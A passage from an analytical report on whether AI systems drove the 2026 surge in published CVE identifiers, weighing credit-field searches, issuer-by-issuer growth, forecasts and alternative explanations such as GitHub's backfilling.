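| CVE-2026-2763 in Firefox: seven people "using Claude from Anthropic" | yes | yes | Claude helped, but not how much |
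| "openai/gpt-5.5-cyber-preview (reasoning level: high)" | yes | yes | the model is the only finder named |
| CVE-2026-5194 in wolfSSL: "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | no | yes | nothing |
| "Khai Tran \| OpenAI" | no | yes | nothing |
| CVE-2026-6784, a Firefox 150 roll-up: Mozilla's own staff | no | no | nothing, though AI found many of the bugs |

The two OpenAI credits come from GCVE's *Vulnerability Credits*, which lists 27 different credit texts containing the company's name. Among the ten most common, only one names a model, and it appears on four advisories. Most of the others name OpenAI staff or a team, who may have found the flaws by hand. Credits for the same person also vary, with "Amy Burnett of OpenAI" on 11 advisories and "Amy Burnett | OpenAI" on three. Some credits name the security firm Trail of Bits "in collaboration with OpenAI", which could mean that OpenAI supplied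 a model, money or people.

Even a clear credit can be classified in more than one way. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses a database of 41,299 finders built from CVE records and other sources, of which only 14 are AI systems. If a credit says that a person found a flaw "using Claude", Mosk counts the person as the finder and records Claude separately as an instrument. This makes sense for a study of how human researchers compete with AI, but treating the 14 systems' finds as the total for AI would leave out all the Firefox 148 bugs.

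### Issuers that leave the field empty

Syed also took a census of 4,889 records published in the summer of 2026 and found credits in 46.9% of them. The paper gives the period both as 1 June to 14 August and as two weeks in August. The shorter period is almost certainly right, because the census has only 416 Linux records, fewer than the 432 the kernel team published on 19 and 20 July alone.

| Issuer | Records | Share with credits |
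| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 570 | 0% |
| VulnCheck | 473 | 92% |
| Microsoft | 438 | 0% |
| Linux | 416 | 0% |
| WPScan | 342 | 100% |
| VulDB | 291 | nearly 100% |
| Red Hat | 143 | 57% |
| Apache | 96 | 62% |
| MITRE | 86 | 0% |

GitHub, Microsoft and Linux account for 29% of the census, and a search of the credit field can't find any of their flaws. This gap is especially important for AI because AI systems have heavily searched Linux and the open-source projects on GitHub. The same search covers VulDB's router flaws and WPScan's WordPress plugins almost completely, so two AI systems with equal results could have very different counts if one searched plugins and the other searched the kernel.

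GitHub asks reporters for credits, has the credited person accept them and shows them on the advisory page, but it doesn't include them in the CVE record. Syed checked 238 GitHub CVE records whose advisory pages all named someone, and none had a credit. A GitHub employee explained in March 2023 that GitHub had postponed adding credits to its data files because doing so would have made the project two to three times as much work. Syed found in August 2026 that neither the files nor the CVE records had credits yet.

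In a mailing list reply in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, Kroah-Hartman, writing as Greg KH (2026), said that issuers may leave the credits field empty because the CVE Program doesn't require it. He added that attempts to fill it in cause a lot of "squabbling". He thought most issuers don't bother, which is a little too strong, since 16 of the 37 issuers with at least 20 records in Syed's census never filled in the field and 13 did so at least 95% of the time.

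In its trial for AI companies that issue identifiers, the CVE Program doesn't ask them to name the model that found a flaw, so it has missed one chance to make AI credits easier to search for.

In Mosk's sample of 176,384 identifiers published from January 2024 to October 2026, the credit field named a finder for 43.4%. Mosk then added suppliers' advisories, bug bounty pages, open-source databases and the notes that developers attach to fixes, which raised the share to 73.0% and left 47,630 identifiers with no known finder. Chrome's release notes always name a finder, but only 30% of entries in Microsoft's update guide and 25% of the kernel's fixes do.

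### VulnCheck's April search

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, VulnCheck tried to find out which identifiers had resulted from it. Anthropic had published no complete list, so VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and read the matches. Its results, with two further filters applied to its published table, were:

| Filter | Records left |
| --- | --- |
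| "Anthropic" anywhere in the record | 75 |
| Anthropic or its collaborators in the credits | 40 |
| Claude named in the credits | 38 |
| Claude named, without the outside firm Calif.io | 29 |
| linked to Project Glasswing | 1 |

Of the 75 records that matched the search, 35 describe flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' software that connects to them. Nothing about these records suggests that an AI system found the flaws. Excluding them leaves 40, so quoting the raw total would almost double the count.

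Requiring the word "Claude" in the credit removes two more CVEs. One is the wolfSSL flaw credited to Carlini. His FreeBSD credit in the same table does mention Claude, so he may have used it for both. The other is an OpenSSL flaw credited to two people from AISLE and one from Anthropic. If both companies count it, adding their totals counts it twice.

Calif.io, an independent security firm that runs the Month of AI-Discovered Bugs, credits its finds to itself "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". VulnCheck counts 10 of these finds, but its table lists nine, eight in wolfSSL and one in the web server NGINX. VulnCheck seems to have included Carlini's wolfSSL flaw by mistake. The nine are evidence of what Claude can do, but they don't measure the output of Anthropic's own researchers, so whether to count them depends on the question.

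Only CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw, passes the last filter. VulnCheck describes it as explicitly attributed to Glasswing and Mythos Preview, but the credit is "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", which mentions neither. VulnCheck must have made the link from another source, presumably Anthropic's own account of the flaw. Earlier models such as Opus 4.6 are also called Claude, so a credit search can't separate their finds from Mythos Preview's.

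A result of one is also a poor measure of how many flaws the project had found by then. Anthropic had described three others, in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, which had no identifiers yet because the details were still secret. Repeating the search after the release of Firefox 150 would have missed its 271 Mythos bugs, because the roll-up identifiers credited only Mozilla's staff.

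VulnCheck warned that credits are inconsistent and incomplete. Its figures are useful because it published the credit text for all 40 identifiers, so readers can apply a different filter.

### The 1,061 identifiers of early 2026

By July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) had reported a much larger number, 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Garrity combined his own list, which began as a record of Anthropic's finds, with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. The total is about 3% of the roughly 35,000 identifiers that his other figures imply for the half-year.

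The Berkeley list is a daily count covering many companies' AI systems. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva et al., 2026), a paper from AISLE, describes it as a census of CVEs "attributed to agentic systems", meaning AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. The description leaves open the most important point, which is whether the attribution comes from the CVE record, the finder's announcement or Berkeley's own judgement. Garrity doesn't explain Berkeley's criteria either. "Agentic" is also narrower than "AI-assisted", his term for the combined list, so the two lists may follow different rules.

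The ActiveMQ flaw CVE-2026-34197 is a borderline case of agentic discovery. Naveen Sunkavally gave Claude a few basic prompts and a running copy of the software to test its ideas on. He described the result as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human", which Garrity quoted in May. The discovery was AI-assisted by any definition, but whether it was agentic depends on how much weight a classifier gives to the prompts and the test setup. The division of labour is public only because Sunkavally talked about it.

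Company lists raise a larger problem. AISLE's public list had 287 identifiers in 78 projects by July, according to Simecek and colleagues. AISLE's *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (2026) credits the company's AI system with discovering all 12 flaws in OpenSSL's January release. The OpenSSL record in VulnCheck's April table names two people at "Aisle Research" and no AI system. These flaws belong in Berkeley's census if it accepts AISLE's word, but many of them don't if it requires the record to mention AI. Some of the 287 date from 2025, but the choice could still change a total of 1,061 by up to a quarter. AISLE knows better than anyone how it found a flaw, but it has a commercial interest in crediting the system it sells.

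Kjoelen (2026), in *The Mythos Hype Index*, used a stricter filter, counting only identifiers that explicitly credit a language model, and found fewer than 200 by 12 May. Kjoelen, chief information security officer at the security company Barracuda, took this as a sign that AI's effect was arriving more slowly than predicted, but noted that many organisations may not mention their tools. New disclosures in May and June explain part of the gap between this count and 1,061, but the stricter filter probably explains much of it.

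Kjoelen's index measures the share of CVE identifiers that credit a language model against a target of 12.8%. If only 46.9% of records have any credits, as in Syed's census, about 27% of those records would have to credit a language model to reach the target. The index could therefore indicate that AI's effect is overhyped just because issuers leave the credits field blank.

### Fourteen exploited flaws

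Garrity compared the 1,061 identifiers with VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and found 14 matches, or 1.3%. The matches include flaws in Microsoft Windows, Linux and the publishing software Ghost. One of the 14 was among the 126 identifiers he had traced to Anthropic's ledger. He concluded that AI-found flaws were no more likely to be exploited than others, which he says are exploited at a rate of 1.4%.

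The two rates measure different things. The 1.4% is the 495 vulnerabilities that joined the catalogue in the first half of 2026 divided by the number of identifiers published in that period, but many of the 495 had been public for months or years. Only about 200 vulnerabilities became known as exploited within 31 days of publication, which would be around 0.6% of the half-year's identifiers. That figure is too low for a fair comparison, since some of the 14 may have taken longer than 31 days. In Mosk's sample, which offers a better comparison, attackers exploited about 1% of all identifiers within two or three months.

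Fourteen is a small number to compare with any of these rates. If the 1,061 were a random sample of AI-found flaws, the true rate could be from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Adding or removing one flaw, such as the ActiveMQ flaw that attackers have since used, changes the observed rate by about 7% of its value. Garrity's figures make it unlikely that AI-found flaws were several times more dangerous than others during that period, but they can't show that the risk was equal.

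They also cover only a short period. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported that Glasswing began in April and that Microsoft's and OpenAI's programmes began in May. Garrity's median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, so attackers had had little chance to exploit anything published in June.

Exploitation rates also depend on which products the flaws are in. Mosk found that before Glasswing, attackers exploited 1.8% of the flaws in its member companies' software within two months, compared with 0.9% elsewhere. If many of the 1,061 are in widely used products, 1.3% might be low for that group. Garrity doesn't adjust for the mix of products.

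### Errors in both directions

Searching the catalogue for the names of AI companies and models can also overcount the exploited flaws that AI found, because it would pick up flaws in AI products. Garrity identified 28 known exploited vulnerabilities *in* AI products in the same half-year, compared with 14 that AI had helped to *find*. Mixing the two groups could make AI-found flaws look especially dangerous.

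A search for AI credits can also pick up vulnerabilities where AI only helped write the report. A credit such as "with assistance from Claude" could mean that the model discovered the flaw, wrote a test for it or improved the English. The "tool" credit type isn't meant for writing aids, but a free-text credit can mention one, and issuers have no easy way to check how the AI was used. Nobody seems to have documented a clear case. Such cases may be rare, since someone who only wanted help with the wording has little reason to mention it in a CVE record.

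Omissions are probably the larger error, though credits alone can't show how large. Mosk instead compares companies with and without access to Mythos Preview. After the launch, the 13 companies with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The increase was about 36 identifiers per company per month. Over six months, that is roughly 2,800 additional identifiers from 13 companies and one model, compared with the 1,061 that Garrity attributed to all AI systems in the first half of the year.

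The periods overlap only from April to June, so the difference doesn't measure the missing credits. Mosk's estimate also includes any change in how companies number their flaws, such as Google's new practice for Chrome, but leaving Google out lowers the increase only from about 2.2 times to about 2.0 times. The estimate misses whatever both groups of companies found with other AI models. It gives a plausible size for the effect of access, but it can't identify any of the individual flaws.

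## The 2026 total: what more than 100,000 identifiers say about AI

A search for AI credits misses every flaw whose record doesn't mention AI. The overall total avoids this problem because it includes every published record. If AI systems are finding many more flaws than people did, the total should be higher than it would have been without them. That baseline is hard to estimate because the total also grows when new organisations start issuing identifiers, existing ones change their rules, or someone works through a backlog.

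People often treat the publication of a flaw as its discovery. On 2 November Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, quoted a comment that 3% of all the critical software bugs in recorded history had been found in the past month, and agreed that it was "a new world". The comment makes this mistake, because CVE records show only when an issuer published a flaw.

### The totals and the forecasts

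Counts differ even for 2025. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from the AI research institute Epoch AI, has 47,801 identifiers for that year. Trend Micro (2026) gives 48,185, and FIRST, an international association of security response teams, counted 49,972, according to Computer Weekly. runZero's audit found only 40,480 because it sorted records by the year in the identifier.

The sources also disagree on when the 2026 total passed 100,000. VulnCheck's count was 100,222 on 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), but the tracking site CVE.ICU had only 97,664 the next morning. Epoch AI's monthly figures added up to 100,928 on 21 November and 109,348 by 5 December, about 2.3 times the 2025 total.

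In February FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 identifiers for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). In June it raised the forecast to about 66,000. In September CISA cited a projection of 96,000, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). The total had passed all three forecasts by mid-November. If issuers keep up November's daily pace, the year will end at about 124,000, above the top of FIRST's original interval.

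The next table shows Epoch's monthly counts beside a forecast that Jerry Gamblin, one of FIRST's forecasters, made in early May from data through April.

| Month | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 compared with 2025 | Gamblin's May forecast for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | 1.0 times | |
| February | 3,671 | 4,417 | 1.2 times | |
| March | 3,993 | 5,923 | 1.5 times | |
| April | 4,028 | 5,649 | 1.4 times | |
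| May | 3,977 | 6,824 | 1.7 times | 5,326 |
| June | 3,672 | 7,815 | 2.1 times | 5,498 |
| July | 3,725 | 9,756 | 2.6 times | 5,761 |
| August | 3,498 | 12,252 | 3.5 times | 5,499 |
| September | 4,312 | 14,922 | 3.5 times | 5,736 |
| October | 4,235 | 17,001 | 4.0 times | 5,784 |
| November | 3,009 | 17,223 | 5.7 times | 5,593 |

Comparisons between CVE counts and forecasts depend on which forecast is used. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that publications from January to April were 46% above FIRST's February forecast, and APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats the figure. But Gamblin gives that forecast as 43,757 for the year, whereas the published median was 59,427. Dividing the published median among the months in the same proportions gives about 18,800 for January to April, and the actual count of 20,293 was only 8% higher. Measured against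 the median, publications were slightly above forecast in early 2026, and the large departure came later.

### Growth issuer by issuer

Gamblin's colleagues at Empirical Security tried to find out when growth had changed. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a segmented Poisson model, a standard tool for counts whose growth rate may shift, to the number of records published each month since 2017. With one shift, such a model typically has the form:

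ln λ_t = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ)

Here λ_t is the expected number of records in month t, a sets the starting level, and b is the initial growth rate. Growth changes in month τ, the change point, and d is the size of the change. If b is 0.01, the expected count grows by about 1% a month, or 13% a year. If d is also 0.01, growth after the change point is about 27% a year. The analysts compared versions of the model using the Bayesian Information Criterion, a score that rewards a close fit but penalises each extra parameter, so a change point is kept only if it improves the fit substantially.

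The model's estimated change point for the whole list is October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI-driven discovery can't have caused it. Consistent with this, Epoch's totals rose about 25% a year, from 24,647 in 2022 to 47,801 in 2025. At that rate, 2026 would have had about 59,600 identifiers, almost exactly FIRST's median. Some of the rise since 2025 would therefore probably have happened anyway, and it is fairer to compare 109,348 with about 60,000 than with the 2025 total of about 48,000.

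Empirical Security then examined each of the 100 largest issuers and found that only 24 had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. The others had held steady or slowed down. VulnCheck and apparently VulDB (the post has "VulnDB", the name of a different database) had been accelerating since they began to issue identifiers, so the analysts didn't attribute their growth to a surge in AI reports.

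Unlike a single total, this method can separate growth at existing issuers from growth caused by new ones, but it doesn't show why an issuer sped up. GitHub began issuing identifiers faster at the end of 2025, and either an influx of AI reports or a decision to number old advisories would produce the same increase.

The count of 24 may also include false alarms. In a Poisson model, the standard deviation is the square root of the average. Gamblin's weekly totals for early 2026 averaged 1,085, which implies a standard deviation of about 33, but the actual figure was 346. Part of that is growth during the period, but issuers also publish in large batches, and a model that allows for so little variation can register a batch as a change of pace.

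The share of issuers is also a poor guide to the share of identifiers, because one issuer can publish hundreds of times as many as another. The analysis evidently predates the steepest part of the rise. According to its subtitle, the flood of AI finds "hasn't fully manifested itself in the CVE ecosystem", which doesn't seem to fit a month with 17,000 new identifiers.

### Severe flaws at 21 organisations

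Epoch AI instead counts only identifiers from 21 "notable" organisations: 17 large suppliers, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and four open-source projects or foundations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). To qualify, an organisation must make widely used software or hardware, or be a major open-source project, and must have published at least 50 identifiers since 2020. Epoch keeps only flaws with a CVSS score of 7.0 or above, using the issuer's own score where there is one and third-party scores otherwise.

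On this measure, the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. Epoch AI found about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, the latter roughly five times the old record. An earlier version of the analysis put June's total at more than 3.5 times the old record, but this fell to just over three times when late scores raised that record from 440 to 490, without any change in what had been discovered.

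Epoch's two datasets together show that most of the growth came from the 21 organisations. Across all issuers, severe identifiers rose from 2,926 in March to 5,421 in July, an increase of about 2,500. The 21 organisations published at most 490 of them in March and about 2,500 in July, so they account for at least 2,000 of the increase, or roughly four-fifths. All other issuers combined added fewer than 500, which is good evidence that small third-party issuers weren't behind the summer rise in severe flaws. GitHub is on Epoch's list only for flaws in its own products, so the 21 organisations' totals exclude its open-source advisories.

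In a footnote to its post, Empirical Security criticises people who pick a set of issuers, add them together and declare that AI has caused a spike. It names nobody, but the description fits Epoch's method. The criticism is only partly fair, because Epoch published its selection rule, which is based on an organisation's importance and not its recent growth. But adding the organisations together hides differences among them. The group includes Chrome, for example, and Google had started assigning CVE identifiers to bugs it used to leave unnumbered. A few very large suppliers could also produce most of a total like July's.

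Epoch also suggests that part of the spike occurred because more people had become interested in looking for bugs. The timing doesn't rule this out, because the announcement that made a powerful model available to some companies also publicized that old code was full of flaws.

### Disclosure and exploitation at Google

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the group found monthly disclosures had risen from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, a factor of 2.1. Epoch's counts for the same months are 4,275 and 12,252, a factor of 2.9.

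Unlike the other two analyses, Google's sorts flaws by whether an AI system probably found them. Half of the flaws it classed as likely AI finds let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google also rated them by its own scale of risk:

| Google's risk rating | Likely found by AI | Found by other means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low | 39% | 69% |
| medium | 58% | 28% |
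| everything above medium (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

Markovic says that AI finds more serious flaws. The AI group does have a larger share of medium-severity flaws and a smaller share of low-severity ones, but the share above medium is the same in both groups. Google's researchers think the difference largely reflects where people point the tools, since research programmes tend to have AI agents audit infrastructure and sensitive boundaries.

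The comparison depends on public information linking a flaw to an AI system, and Google acknowledges that public data undercounts flaws found by AI. The comparison is therefore between flaws known to be found by AI and all others, and the second group must contain many that AI also found. That would make the groups look more alike than they are.

Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds, almost as fast as average monthly disclosures, which rose by nearly four-fifths over the same period on Epoch's figures. If issuers were merely numbering old, harmless flaws, the number of exploited vulnerabilities should have stayed about the same.

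Other trackers show a wider gap. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's threat research unit, Talos, found in October that published vulnerabilities had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had risen 37%. Neither result is strong evidence of who found the flaws. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using language models to study patches and build attacks faster, so AI could raise the exploitation figure even if it discovered no vulnerabilities.

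### Explanations that don't need AI to find anything

Besides AI discovery, there are four common explanations for a higher total. None of the three analyses can separate them all:

| Explanation | Empirical Security | Epoch AI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems find more flaws | no, it dates a speed-up but not the cause | no, though the timing fits | only for flaws with a public link to AI |
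| more issuers | yes, it examines each one | yes, its list of organisations is fixed | no |
| changed numbering practice | no | no | no |
| cleared queues | no | partly, it leaves out GitHub's open-source advisories | no |
| more software | no | partly, its organisations are well established | no |

A supplier that becomes a CNA raises the total only if it numbers flaws that would otherwise have gone without an identifier, rather than flaws MITRE would have numbered. Gamblin found that MITRE's own output fell by 29% in early 2026 and attributed this to more than 400 suppliers and projects assigning their own identifiers.

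A change of practice can matter much more. Epoch's total rose by about 11,400 in 2024, and the Linux kernel team, which took over its own numbering that February, had issued about 3,375 identifiers by autumn. One project's new policy therefore supplied around 30% of that year's growth. There is an older warning against reading a trend into one year. jericho.blog (2026) points to a jump of more than 6,000 from 2020 to 2021, which caused similar alarm, and a fall of 591 the next year. (Epoch's series has no such fall, presumably because it dates records differently.)

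Cleared queues are the best-documented explanation for early 2026. Gamblin compared each issuer's output from January to April with the same months of 2025:

| Issuer | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
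| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub and VulnCheck together added 4,339 identifiers, almost exactly the net growth of the entire list, so the other issuers' gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Gamblin says GitHub had enlarged its team and was deliberately assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only GHSA identifiers. He concluded that this was "not a vulnerability explosion".

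GitHub's Madison Oliver Ficorilli instead attributed the same growth to a change in reporting across the whole ecosystem. Both explanations could be partly right. If GitHub was mostly clearing a queue, many of its new CVE records should refer to advisories published months or years earlier, but neither of them breaks the records down by advisory date.

Flaws in AI software have added to the total, but too few to explain a doubling. Greg Kroah-Hartman's tally for the first half of 2026, on the gregkh account, lists 495 identifiers for one new AI product, OpenClaw. Google counted more than 1,500 disclosures in AI-related software between January and August, which is between 2% and 3% of all disclosures in those months. According to APNIC's summary of FIRST's June update, suppliers were also releasing software about as often as before, but fixing more flaws in each release. If the increase came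 from there being more software, it would be more likely to show up as more products and more releases.

### A naming system, not a census

In "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", a talk at the CVE Program's July forum, Gamblin described CVE as a naming system. If the programme only names flaws, a longer list is not by itself a sign of trouble. He added that only a small fraction of flaws ever need urgent action. In his May analysis, fewer than 1% of the identifiers from GitHub and VulnCheck were in CISA's catalogue or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. He wanted people to track exploitation and repair instead of the total.

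He's right about risk, and much of the talk was aimed at the word "vulnpocalypse" and the panic it causes among executives. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists at least 25 such terms. But his argument doesn't settle whether AI is finding more flaws. In the formula for the count, the number of CVE identifiers can grow because more flaws are known (a rise in F) or because a larger share of known flaws receive identifiers (a rise in p). Gamblin's figures for January to April make a strong case for a rise in p, but they can't be extended to the autumn, when the monthly total was three times as high.

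FIRST's explanation changed within a few weeks. The June update, which Gamblin wrote with Éireann Leverett, used the same 46% figure as his May analysis. But according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), the update named AI tools that hunt for flaws as the main cause and backfilling by GitHub and VulnCheck as a secondary factor. Leverett told SecurityBrief that "our collective ability to find flaws has been structurally transformed". Since both explanations were based on the same four months of data, the change suggests that the totals alone weren't enough to show which was right.

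The forum's survey is also evidence that the total lags behind discovery. According to the CVE Program, some participants reported a tenfold increase in incoming reports, and others reported that internal findings had risen by orders of magnitude. Participants also described backlogs in publishing and delays in issuing identifiers. The survey has no figures for how common this was, but Epoch's total for that month was only 2.6 times the previous year's. When people can't process reports as fast as they arrive, the total depends on how fast they work as well as on how many vulnerabilities there are to find.

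### The case that AI discovery caused the jump

Gamblin trained his forecast on data up to 30 April, so it already included GitHub's and VulnCheck's faster pace, and it projected that pace forward. It predicted 39,197 identifiers for May to November, but issuers published 85,793. The forecast was therefore about 46,600 too low, or 54% of the identifiers published in those months. Backfilling could explain the gap only if GitHub and VulnCheck had together published nearly 6,700 identifiers a month on top of the roughly 1,350 that Gamblin expected from them.

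The timing also fits a contribution from AI. The CVE count for January 2026 was less than 1% above the count for January 2025. The year-on-year increase was 20% in February and 48% in March, when Anthropic and its partners were already using Mythos Preview privately, and it grew further after AI companies gave more defenders access to strong models in April and May. GitHub's backfill explains much of the early increase but not the later one.

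The breadth of the rise is also hard to explain without a common cause. In Garrity's May comparison, the suppliers whose counts had more than doubled, from Chrome to F5, had different owners and different rules for assigning identifiers. Talos counted about 100 Microsoft advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft may have loosened its rules, as Google did for Chrome, and the advisories may include flaws in other companies' components. But bookkeeping could explain all these cases only if many unrelated suppliers had changed their rules in the same few months. A new tool that works on everyone's code is a simpler explanation.

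The severity ratings also don't suggest a backlog of trivial vulnerabilities. According to Epoch, 50% of the identifiers published so far in 2026 were rated high or critical, up from 41% in 2025. This is weaker evidence, since issuers' scores vary and AI-written reports tend to exaggerate severity.

Suppliers' accounts are consistent with the statistics. Mozilla has published the number of bugs that AI models found in Firefox, and Google has confirmed that AI drove the increase in Chrome. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing". Mosk's comparison of companies with and without early access to Mythos Preview also points to AI as a cause. It is the closest thing to an experiment because it accounts for changes that affected both groups.

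Bressers' estimate looks very different from the count of credits. VulnCheck had traced only 442 identifiers to Anthropic by 9 November, which Cornelißen puts at about 0.5% of the year's total. The figures are compatible if most AI finds came from other people and companies and their records don't mention AI. But the 54% above Gamblin's forecast doesn't measure AI's share, because it leaves out AI finds that the forecast had already allowed for and includes any finds from extra manual searching after the spring's publicity.

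AI can also add identifiers without discovering anything. Participants in the forum's survey said that it helped them write records and advisories faster. If that leads maintainers to request identifiers for minor flaws they used to fix quietly, p rises and so does the total. The invented SQLite flaws raised the total through E. These are effects of AI on the catalogue, but they aren't evidence that AI systems are good at finding flaws.

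AI discovery is still the most likely cause of most of the jump since May. Some of the other causes are real but too small to explain it, and the rest would require an implausible coincidence. The evidence for January to April is much weaker, and a chart that starts the AI era on 1 January 2026 would attribute GitHub's backfill to AI.

### Old code and the November plateau

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the existing code. It reasons that software written before 2026 contains a finite number of flaws, and that better tools are finding in months what would have taken years. On this view, much of the 2026 total comes from a one-time backlog of older flaws, and later totals would mostly reflect flaws in new code.

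There are early signs of levelling off. Epoch's monthly total grew by 26% in August, 22% in September, 14% in October and only 1% in November. On 9 November The Register reported that Linus Torvalds saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches to the kernel had peaked.

One month is weak evidence, though. November 2025 had 29% fewer identifiers than October 2025, so the flat count in November 2026 may hide continued growth. The plateau could also mean that issuers and maintainers have reached their capacity. Anthropic's dashboard is consistent with that explanation, since maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by early November.

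If the total falls in 2027, the cause could be that old code is running out of flaws or that people can't process reports fast enough. In the first case, the queues of unprocessed reports should shrink too. In the second, the queues could keep growing, and AI systems could be finding more flaws than ever.
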